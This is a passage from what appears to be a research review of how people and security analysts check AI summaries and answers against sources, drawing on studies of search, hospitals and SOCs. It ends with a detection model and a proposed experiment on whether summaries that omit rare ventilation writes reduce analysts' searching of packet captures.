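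Other surveys seem to contradict this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

The results may differ mainly because the questions differed. Someone who checks one answer in twenty checks "some of the time", but not regularly. None of these figures shows how likely a person is to open the source behind a particular answer. People may also misremember what they checked, like the pilots who recalled cues that had never appeared.

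### How often readers open the sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that recorded behavior directly. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of them were wrong.

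Some answers were a single sentence. Others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were told not to search the web, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

Participants had 1,232 chances to open a source and did so in 318 cases, or 26 percent. Individual rates varied widely. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could and accounted for 180 of the 318 cases. A SOC that tracks only the average rate at which its analysts open captures could miss a similar split between a few who always check and many who never do.

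| What the AI's answer included | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers, but most people who received a wrong answer with sources still accepted it. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, so the wrong answers often looked plausible.

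Theta was also much less accurate than current AI systems. If it had been right 90 percent of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have answered 74 percent of the questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69 percent with sources alone. Showing sources alone, which best protected people from Theta's errors, would then no longer have given the best overall result.

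When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened a source may already have been more careful, so opening it may not explain the whole difference. They still usually answered incorrectly, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Some probably opened a page that didn't contain the fact they needed, or didn't read far enough to find it.

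When the AI gave a correct answer without an explanation, adding source links raised people's average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 34 percent. Most people had not opened the links, so just seeing them seems to have reassured people.

In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher. They checked sources in 64 percent of the cases where they had any. The rate was likely higher partly because the researcher was watching, and partly because these participants often had to ask ChatGPT for sources, and a person who asks for a source probably intends to read it. An observer who sits beside analysts for a day might also see more checking than usual.

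### Fewer clicks after a search summary

The largest record of ordinary behavior comes from web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

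The searches that produced summaries differed from those that didn't, so the summaries alone may not explain why clicks were half as common. Only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53 percent of searches with ten words or more. People often use a one-word search to reach a familiar website, so they would click with or without a summary. Google also disputed the findings, complaining of a "flawed methodology" and a set of searches that did not represent its traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025).

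The researchers also had to reconstruct what people saw by rerunning the searches in April. Some summaries may have appeared or disappeared by then, which would put some searches in the wrong group. If these errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in clicks.

Even if the summaries caused the drop in clicks, that does not necessarily mean people made more errors. A person who wants to know how many ounces are in a pound can read the answer and leave. The websites they would otherwise have visited may also be wrong. Pew Research Center recorded where people went next, but not whether they had learned something false or missed something important.

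People without a summary open a website to find the answer, whereas people who have read one may open the website to check it. Similarly, a SOC analyst without a summary has to open the capture or query the traffic to learn anything about what happened overnight, so a tool that provides one will almost certainly reduce how often analysts open captures. That is a problem only if they stop opening the captures that contain something the summary left out.

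### Checking during a long session

Even people who start out checking carefully may not keep it up. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 people at an industry research lab as they worked with an AI system that divides a question into steps and carries them out. The participants received plans that could contain errors, and had to correct them and find the right answer. They worked through eight questions in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes.

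Before starting, participants rated how far they agreed that they usually verify AI output before using it. The average was 5.31 out of 7, well above their average trust in AI-generated information (3.62). At first they often did check the output, redoing calculations and inspecting the results of individual steps. In the second half, He and colleagues observed them checking less and accepting results that merely looked plausible.

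The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue, but they don't report how many checks participants made, so its size is unknown. The participants may also have learned which steps rarely failed and sensibly stopped examining them. The Berlin students showed no such decline in opening the necessary readings, but they had a fixed set to open, while the people at the research lab had to decide what to examine. An analyst with a summary and a large traffic capture is in a position more like that of the people at the lab.

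### Hospital summaries

The closest professional comparison is hospitals, where doctors read AI summaries of long records and a mistake can harm a patient. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own doctors and one drafted by a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

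Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the accounts without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each account. Attending physicians (senior doctors) compared the two edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

The residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI drafts' text and 44.8 percent of the doctors' text. The attending physicians rated the edited AI versions more complete, with an average score of 3 on a scale from −10 (strongly favoring the doctors' version) to 10 (strongly favoring the AI version). Their ratings showed no significant difference in conciseness, coherence, or overall quality.

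The AI versions did worse on confabulations (false or invented statements). The attending physicians preferred the doctors' version on this point in 52 of the 200 comparisons, though only slightly in 43 of those. They preferred the AI version in 19 and saw no difference in 129.

The residents edited the AI drafts less, and somewhat more false statements remained in them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* links this result to the tendency to trust polished AI text. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The residents may have changed less because the drafts were better to begin with. Nobody counted the false statements before the editing, so we don't know what proportion the residents caught in either kind of draft. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have let more errors through.

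Some of the errors also occurred because the models could not process a whole record at once. The program instead gave them summaries of earlier summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer tools can avoid this problem.

The completeness result favors AI summaries, but it doesn't measure what share of the important events they included. The attending physicians compared two versions on how thoroughly they described how the patient arrived, what treatment they received and how the stay ended, without a list of every important event in the record. The residents added an average of 197 characters to the AI drafts and 359 to the doctors' texts. Added text is the closest measure in the data of residents filling gaps, but it also includes rewording, and the AI drafts probably had fewer gaps to fill.

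Other hospitals may get different results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries in 2025 without knowing which were AI-generated. They found the AI summaries less complete than the physicians', similarly correct and more concise.

The doctors' task in both of these studies was to edit or judge the text, whereas an analyst reads a summary to learn what happened. At NYU Langone, 22 outpatient clinicians used AI summaries in that way. When they opened a patient's record before an appointment, a tool showed them a short summary of the patient's earlier notes. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) compared the time the clinicians spent reviewing records in the three months before and after they received the tool.

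Average time on the review screen fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Six of the 17 clinicians with complete data spent more time than before. The logs did not separate time spent reading the original notes from time spent reading the summaries, because both appeared on the same screen. In a survey after one month, five of the 22 clinicians said that they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. The study had few participants, all volunteers interested in new technology, and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general.

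### Checking a statement and searching for a gap

In these studies, most checks started from something the AI had written. A reader who doubts that Brazil has two thirds of South America's population knows to look up the populations of Brazil and South America. In the example night shift, if the summary lists a controller restart at 1:15 a.m., an analyst can go to that time in the capture, find the controller's address and check whether it restarted.

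The analyst has no such starting point for the three ventilation writes, because the summary does not mention them. The analyst would have to think of the kinds of events that might be missing and search for each one. This is also more work, since a summary with 12 statements needs only 12 checks, however large the capture is, while looking for omissions means searching all 100,000 packets.

Spot checks would help little. Suppose the analyst reads 1,000 packets chosen at random, which is 1 percent of the capture. The chance of seeing at least one of the three writes is:

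1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 percent

An analyst who checks a summary's statement against the source usually gets a clear answer. If the analyst searches the source for omissions and finds nothing, that could mean either that the summary left out nothing important or that the analyst searched for the wrong things.

Readers can also sometimes spot false statements from the text itself. Among the people in Ryser and colleagues' own survey who had encountered false AI answers, 58 percent said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Some described answers that were inconsistent or contradicted common sense. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People answered correctly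 30 percent of the time when they saw a contradictory explanation and 17 percent when they saw a consistent one. There were only three contradictory explanations, so those questions may simply have been easier, but the result is plausible. A summary that omits the three writes can be consistent throughout, leaving no contradiction for the analyst to notice.

Readers sometimes notice what a summary omits. The outpatient clinicians at NYU Langone left optional feedback on 444 summaries, marking 86 as too short or missing important information and only 13 as inaccurate. Clinicians may already know the patient or have read the notes, which lets them tell that something is missing, but the feedback can't include gaps that nobody noticed.

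People find it easier to recognize an omission when something points to it. Lin and colleagues had their detector list important sentences from patients' records that an AI summary did not cover. Two doctors reviewed the lists for 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 medically meaningful omissions per summary. Because the doctors were checking a list, the test did not measure how many omissions they would have found with only the summary and the record.

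Software can have a similar difficulty. Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a method that replaces one fact in the source with alternatives and measures whether the summary becomes a less likely description of the altered source. If the likelihood barely changes, the summary probably left the fact out. But a person or program first has to choose which fact to test.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides the nearest measure of how often people notice gaps in everyday use of AI. It analyzed 9,830 conversations with the company's AI model Claude. In about 12 percent, Claude produced something such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts than users in the others. "Missing context" may include background that Claude needed from the user,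 which is different from an event that a document left out. The analysis also could not detect checks that people made outside the conversation.

None of these studies gave people an accurate but incomplete summary and its source, then counted how many searched the source for what was missing. They provide much better evidence about how people treat false statements than about how they treat omissions.

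### Does fluent writing itself reduce checking?

Readers may skip the source because the AI has usually been right, because opening the source takes time, or because the text is so well written that it seems trustworthy. Only the last reason is an effect of fluency. To separate it from the other two, an experiment would have to present the same facts in smooth and in clumsy prose, with the same record of accuracy and the same links, and count how often people opened the sources.

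Kim and colleagues suggest that fluency helps make explanations persuasive, but their experiment did not vary it separately. Answers with explanations were longer, gave more reasons and were more polished. Explanations had only a small effect on how often people checked sources, and the overall effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the AI was wrong, people opened a source 22 percent of the time with an explanation and 28 percent without one. When it was right, the figures were 25 and 28 percent.

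Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. This is evidence about trust rather than checking, since people who trust an answer may still check it if the stakes are high. Anthropic gives polish as one possible reason users questioned Claude's documents and programs less. Other possible reasons it gives are that accuracy matters less in some of those tasks and that people test programs by running them.

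The NYU Langone experiment with residents gives us reason to be cautious about blaming fluency. In group discussions, the attending physicians attributed many of the false statements in the AI versions to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The residents had left these passages in even though some did not read smoothly.

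## How do security analysts use and check AI output?

Security analysts examine doubtful evidence for a living, so they may check AI output more carefully than people who click on search results. Only a few researchers have recorded what analysts actually do, and they have nearly always studied office or university networks. In the most detailed test, analysts at Google compared AI summaries with the underlying case records.

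### Incident summaries at Google

When Google's analysts finish investigating an incident, they summarize it in a few sentences for the affected staff, auditors and lawyers. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested whether a language model could write these summaries. They chose 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five categories. They removed the analyst's summary from each case record, or ticket, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize the rest.

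Eighteen analysts took part in the research, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience. In the first experiment, 15 of the analysts read tickets and compared each ticket's original summary with the AI summary, labeled only A and B. They said which was better and why, which produced 211 comparisons.

| Kind of incident | Preferred the human summary | Said the AI summary lacked details | Said the AI summary had factual errors |
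|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some of the missing details were important. After an employee exposed a secret key, the human summary reported no evidence that anyone had used it, but the AI summary omitted this finding. In one of the factual errors, an AI summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had already run.

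But the human summaries had gaps too. In 41 percent of the comparisons, analysts credited the AI summary with better detail. One human summary left out how the attacker got in and the several accounts the attacker created. The humans and the model were therefore about even on omissions, but the humans made far fewer false statements, which analysts found in only 4 percent of the human summaries they compared.

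These percentages show how often analysts gave each reason for their choices. Nobody checked the summaries against a list of events that each should have contained, so the figures do not measure what share of events the summaries captured. Each AI summary appeared in about four comparisons, so 35 percent of comparisons is not the same as 35 percent of summaries.

The prompt probably caused some of the omissions, because it called for two or three sentences for a junior colleague, without technical words, code or dates. The model is also old. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 test alarms correctly, and both mistakes were real attacks it dismissed as false alarms. But judging an alarm is a different task from summarizing a case, so this result doesn't show how much a newer model would leave out of a summary.

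A ticket also differs from a packet capture because it contains what an analyst has already noticed and written down. If Google's investigators had overlooked one of an attacker's steps, that step would probably have been missing from the ticket and both summaries, and the people comparing the summaries would have had no reason to mention it. When a model summarizes a night of BACnet traffic, nobody has yet picked out the important events.

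### Editing the drafts

In a second experiment, the analysts wrote summaries of incidents they had not yet seen in the study. They started half of the summaries from a blank page and half from an AI draft.

Analysts edited 75 drafts. They reported that 43 percent needed at least a moderate amount of added detail and another 29 percent needed a little. The median edit changed 27 percent of the draft. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

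Analysts added at least a little detail to 72 percent of the drafts and corrected facts in 59 percent. Yet Kramer and colleagues report that the analysts worried less about missing details than about false statements, which several found tiring to look for. This may be because a missing detail is easy to add right after reading the ticket. An analyst who had read only the summary might worry just as little about omissions, with less justification.

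The instructions for both experiments first told the analysts to read the ticket. The results show that experienced analysts can find omissions when they are asked to check and the source is short. In the first experiment, the median analyst needed less than three and a half minutes to review a ticket and both summaries. The results don't show that analysts would open the source without being asked, or that they would find three writes among 100,000 packets. Nobody counted the omissions that remained after editing.

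Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77 percent of 150 comparisons and the original in 11 percent. This is encouraging for a SOC that wants to use AI drafts, but the drafts may not fully explain the preference. The original writers worked during ordinary days, possibly under pressure, while the participants had a list of what a good summary contains. Comparing the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that participants wrote without a draft, under the same conditions, would have isolated the effect of the AI much better.

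One participant said that writing the summary "helps me verify that I've answered all the original questions" and followed every lead. An analyst who starts from a finished draft may skip that review, which these ratings would not capture.

### Questions about raw evidence

Analysts often use AI to explain evidence they already have. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, so the analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted it to explain.

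In about 31 percent of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command found during an investigation would do. In another 22 percent they asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11 percent were about program code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 percent.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence and make the decisions themselves. That may be true, but analysts can get a verdict they didn't ask for, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behavior, described the risks and recommended what to do next.

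These analysts saw the raw command before they asked GPT-4 about it. GPT-4 could mislead them about what the command did, but they had already seen the command even if GPT-4 left it out of its answer. An analyst with a night summary reads the prose first and may never see the packets, so careful habits at eSentire are weak evidence of how analysts would treat a summary.

The records also can't show whether analysts checked GPT-4's answers or whether those answers were right. They contain only limited evidence of how analysts reacted to mistakes. One analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors.

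### An AI companion in a university SOC

A better record of checking comes from the university SOC where two researchers worked as analysts. Banstola and colleagues built an AI companion there that investigates an alarm by itself, doing the routine searches and lookups and then drafting the report that closes the ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

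Analysts put only three tickets through the companion in the first four weeks, because it presented the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts were used to attaching screenshots of the original pages, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then had the companion take the screenshots automatically. By the last four weeks, analysts were using it for about half of the SOC's tickets, though the researchers and analysts had also improved its instructions.

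The final reports were very close to the companion's drafts, with a median similarity of 96.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. A report written from scratch still scored about 50 because it named the same devices and addresses. Analysts used 35 drafts word for word and completely rejected the text of 10.

The companion's screen showed every search and its raw result. The researchers do not report how often analysts read these, but the tickets contain indirect signs of checking. Analysts added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, which suggests that they had looked at some source themselves. They asked the companion for raw evidence on six tickets, told it that it had missed a step on four, and asked it to search more widely on two.

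On 12 tickets they also supplied information by hand, such as the device or user involved, because the companion's searches had found nothing. Analysts noticed and repaired these omissions, but a report's failure to identify the device is obvious because analysts look for that detail on every ticket. If a summary left out three ventilation writes, nothing in it would show that they were missing.

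Analysts caught one clear fabrication, a web domain the companion had invented, when one of them asked where it came from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. It is some evidence of vigilance, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

The analysts' final verdicts are more informative. The published counts give the following breakdown:

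| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed the companion's verdict on 36 tickets, making it less alarming in 34 of them. They often had context that the companion lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 "uncertain" tickets they closed as benign involved a tunneling service, which lets outsiders reach a private computer. That looks suspicious in a log but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own equipment.

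The analysts overturned none of the companion's 38 benign verdicts. All of them may have been correct, since most alarms are benign and the analysts chose which tickets to give the companion. But if the companion missed evidence of an attack, it would most likely give a benign verdict, and these tickets include no example of an analyst catching such a mistake.

The screenshots would not help much with this problem. An analyst can use them to confirm a lookup the companion made, but not to discover a search it should have made and didn't.

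### A tool that leads analysts into the logs

AI assistance can also make raw evidence easier to reach. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe how two researchers spent six months in 2025 inside a company's SOC, building tools with its analysts. One tool turned an analyst's description of an investigation into a log search.

The company's log system had its own query language, which was difficult to use. Analysts who could not write a good query in a reasonable time contacted the affected employee instead, and often had to wait for a reply. One analyst said that with the new tool they could get richer data and needed to contact users less often.

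This tool could therefore lead analysts to examine logs more often, whereas a summary may give them a reason not to. Hahn and colleagues did not count searches before and after introducing it, so the increase is plausible but unmeasured. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. The researchers leave the effect on analysts' skill and judgment to future work.

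### What practitioners say about checking

Practitioners appear to choose tasks for AI partly by how long the output takes to check. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 posts about language models from security forums on Reddit. Posters most often discussed using the models to sort alarms and respond to incidents. When they described tools they had adopted, they focused more on low-risk tasks that they could control and check easily.

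Many posters reported working faster but also complained about unreliable answers and the effort of verifying them. They rarely described letting a model handle an incident from start to finish. The posters had chosen to join these discussions and were anonymous, so Nath and colleagues could not confirm their jobs or observe whether they checked answers as much as they said.

Practitioners may also check AI output less carefully when its explanation looks well supported. In one survey with interviews, they were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. An incomplete summary can easily seem well supported if it gives times and addresses for the events it does report.

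### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some evidence suggests AI help improves analysts' results. Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alarms, sponsored a study of 148 professionals that reported gains in both speed and accuracy. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but it is plausible, because an assistant that gathers evidence saves a lot of routine work. However, the study concerns work on alarms, and the three ventilation writes didn't set off any alarms.

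Analysts can also judge alarms correctly without understanding them well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms, and asked them to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. The analysts had their usual tools and did not evaluate any AI output.

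The analysts' decisions were correct 83 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. In some cases, analysts said information was missing although they had the tools to find it.

A person can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, or recognize a familiar kind of false alarm without knowing what triggered it. An analyst who agrees with an AI verdict may also be right without having understood the evidence. Moosmann and colleagues studied only one SOC and do not generalize from it, but the gap between correct verdicts and understanding is large enough that verdicts alone are a doubtful measure of whether an analyst checked.

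In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave the same security tasks to two groups of master's students. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model they liked.

The group with AI did better on most of the easier tasks. In one question, 88 percent of those with AI recognized that a legitimate message was not phishing, compared with 18 percent of those without. The advantage was less consistent on hard tasks. Several students with AI chose the wrong defense in one question, and some gave answers that sounded competent but did not fit the situation.

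The AI group's answers were also more alike. When asked to match four defenses to four threats, everyone in that group gave the same answer for two of the defenses. In the other group, no more than 55 percent agreed on an answer for either one. If two analysts in a SOC read the same summary, the second may therefore not be an independent check on the first.

Pekaric and colleagues interpret some of their results as signs of over-reliance, but they did not record whether students checked the models' answers. The groups were also small and differed in average age, and students may not behave like working analysts.

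### What analysts look at with and without a tool

None of these studies focused on control networks, and the ratings from PAIEL's seven analysts did not cover how often they opened packets. No known study has logged how often analysts inspect packets with and without an AI summary on any network.

The closest comparison involves a support tool that is not a language model. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) first observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC as they thought aloud through 400 investigations. The researchers had replayed traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, so they knew which alarms were real. They recorded which kinds of information each analyst considered, such as related alarms, the affected machine's normal behavior, and signs that the attack had succeeded.

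The analysts often relied on assumptions and did not consider all the relevant evidence. They had no support tool at this stage, so automation can't be the only cause of incomplete checking.

Kersten and colleagues then built a support tool into the system where analysts view alarms, and observed another group of four analysts in 36 investigations. For real attacks, analysts with the tool collected all the relevant information in significantly fewer actions than analysts without it. The experiment was small, but it shows why a count of opened packets could mislead, since an analyst who opens fewer packets may have stopped checking or may have found the right ones sooner.

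## When would a summary cause more missed events, and how could this be tested?

Whether a summary increases or reduces missed events depends on how often it reports an event, what analysts do with the report, and how many events they would have found without the summary. The arithmetic below combines these factors using illustrative numbers, since nobody has measured most of the real values for BACnet traffic.

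### A model of detection

Take one important event in a night's capture that sets off no alarm. Five probabilities matter:

- r: the summary reports the event
- a: the analyst acts on that report
- v: the analyst searches the packets even though the summary doesn't mention the event
- d: an analyst who searches the packets spots the event
- u: an analyst with no summary searches the packets

An analyst without a summary has to search the traffic to catch an event. An analyst with one can catch the event by acting on what the summary reports, but still has to search if the summary omits it.

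chance with a summary = r·a + (1 − r)·v·d

chance without a summary = u·d

Suppose the summary reports 80 percent of events and analysts act on 95 percent of those reports. When the summary omits an event, 10 percent of analysts search the packets, compared with 50 percent of analysts who have no summary. Anyone who searches has a 60 percent chance of spotting the event. Then:

without a summary: 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent

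with a summary: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 77 percent

Analysts detect more than twice as many events overall with the summary, but their detection rate for the events it omits falls from 30 percent to 6 percent (0.1 × 0.6). Out of 100 events, they catch about 52 more of the 80 that the summary reports and about five fewer of the 20 that it omits.

A summary causes analysts to miss more events of a kind that the tool usually leaves out. If the summary includes only 10 percent of unwanted writes, analysts with a summary catch about 15 percent of them, half as many as analysts without one.

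This loss can go unnoticed when results are averaged across all events. Suppose that 82 of the 100 events are outages, which the tool reports 95 percent of the time, and 18 are unwanted writes, which it reports 10 percent of the time. The tool still reports about 80 percent of all events and analysts still catch about 77 of them, but the number of unwanted writes they catch falls from 5.4 to 2.7.

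### The break-even point

Setting the two formulas equal and solving for r gives the share of events that the summary must report to do as well as no summary:

r = d(u − v) ÷ (a − v·d) = 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.27

With these numbers, a tool increases detection of a kind of event if it reports more than 27 percent of those events, and reduces detection if it reports less. That threshold is low, although some of the small models that summarized data from home health sensors did not reach it.

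The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Omitted events caught without a summary | Omitted events caught with a summary | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30% | 6% | 0.27 |
| Omitted events are harder for everyone to spot (d = 0.2 for these events) | 10% | 2% | 0.11 |
| The summary makes analysts search less carefully (d = 0.3 with a summary) | 30% | 3% | 0.29 |
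| Analysts act on only half of the reports (a = 0.5) | 30% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Analysts without a summary rarely search (u = 0.1) | 6% | 6% | 0 |

A tool may well omit the same events that people find hard to spot, such as a write that looks routine. The summary then does less harm, because analysts without one would also have missed most of these events. If analysts search less carefully because of something they read in the summary, for instance that ventilation ran normally, detection of omitted events halves again. The break-even point barely moves, though, because so few analysts with a summary search at all.

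How analysts respond to the reports matters more. If a summary describes a dangerous write so blandly that half of the analysts reading it ignore the write, the tool has to report more than half of all such writes for analysts to miss no more of them than they would without summaries.

A summary can do almost no harm if analysts would open almost no packets without it. With u at 0.02, they would catch only 1.2 percent of events without a summary. This may be the case in a SOC where analysts only respond to alarms.

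The students in the flight simulation were at the other extreme, since those without an aid responded correctly to 84 percent of events. The aid handled 88 percent of events correctly, and Skitka's figures imply that it had to handle about 77 percent to match having no aid, if its failures stayed evenly divided between missed events and wrong instructions. A tool has to be more accurate to help people who are better at finding events themselves.

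The model assumes a fixed v, but analysts will probably search less as the tool improves. If r rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and v falls from 0.1 to 0.02, overall detection rises to 90 percent, but detection of omitted events falls to 1.2 percent. The model also leaves out false statements in the summary, the time the summary saves, and clues in it that lead analysts to events it omitted.

### An experiment with three groups

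Researchers can estimate r, which is the tool's event recall, without any analysts. The other values require an experiment with people. It could follow the flight simulation in giving everyone the same event, with and without an aid:

| What the analysts receive | What their results measure |
|---|---|
| No summary | How often they search (u) and what they then find (d) |
| A summary that reports the event | How often they act on a report (a) |
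| A summary that omits the event | How often they search anyway (v) and what they then find (d) |

The researchers would randomly assign analysts to the groups. The event could be the three writes from the example night shift, which cut one floor's fresh air at 5:40 a.m. The two summaries should be identical except for the sentence about the writes. The summary without that sentence must not misdescribe the writes elsewhere, because a misdescription would test for commission errors instead.

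Comparing the first and third groups tests whether the summary causes analysts to miss what it omits. If the third group searches less often, the summary has discouraged verification. If both groups search equally often but the third finds less, the summary has changed how analysts look at the packets. If both groups catch the writes equally often, there is no sign in this experiment that the summary does harm.

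Each analyst would work several simulated shifts in the same building, and the writes would occur in one of the later shifts. The earlier summaries should be accurate and complete, so that analysts can form habits before the test. Researchers should tell every analyst who receives a summary that it may be incomplete, as an honest supplier would.

Each person should face only one such event. In the Berlin experiments, people checked more after meeting a fault that the aid had failed to announce, so a second event would test a warier analyst. One event can be enough to show an effect. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports that people who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at detecting a single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour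 session than when it came in the last ten.

Every group also needs the same ordinary alarms to investigate, because the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed disappeared when people had no other work. The alarms should involve different devices and times of night from the writes, or analysts might come across the writes while investigating the alarms.

Part of the software already exists. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an open-source web application for experiments on security analysis. It includes 73 true and false alarms about accounts that logged in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. In an experiment that used it, participants averaged 16 to 21 seconds per alarm. At that speed, all 73 would take less than half an hour, so several shifts would require more alarms or harder ones. Researchers would also have to add a packet viewer that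 logs what analysts open, as the Berlin simulation did with readings.

The log should record when analysts open the capture, which search filters they use, how long they spend and which packets they display. An analyst who filters for a device named in the summary is probably checking a statement, while one who filters for all WriteProperty requests may be looking for omissions. Researchers should count a detection only if the analyst's shift report identifies the writes as something to follow up. If an analyst displayed the writes but did not report them, researchers can then ask what the analyst saw.

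The group without a summary is the hardest to design. If its instructions say to search every capture, u will be nearly 1 and the summary will look more harmful than it is. If nothing gives these analysts a reason to look, u will be close to zero and the summary will look harmless. All three groups should therefore get the same instruction, such as "Report anything that needs follow-up". The researchers should first find out how often analysts in working SOCs search captures when no alarm has gone off.

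A fourth group could receive the same incomplete facts as a bare list, to test whether fluent prose itself reduces searching.

### Why the event must be rare

People become worse at finding something when it rarely appears. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) describes earlier studies in which observers often missed rare but important targets, such as weapons in bags and abnormalities in medical images.

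Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, found a similar pattern in a simulated security task. For 40 minutes, 24 people watched a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers. They had to press a key within three seconds whenever the newest entry in a column matched one already there. Matches appeared in 5 or 20 percent of updates, and the list updated 8 or 16 times a minute.

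| Speed | Detected when 5% of updates contained a match | Detected when 20% did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

Rarity made no difference at the slower speed and a large difference at the faster one. But each condition had only six people, and the interaction between rarity and speed fell just short of statistical significance. Detection stayed at about 80 percent for half an hour, then fell to 69 percent in the last ten minutes.

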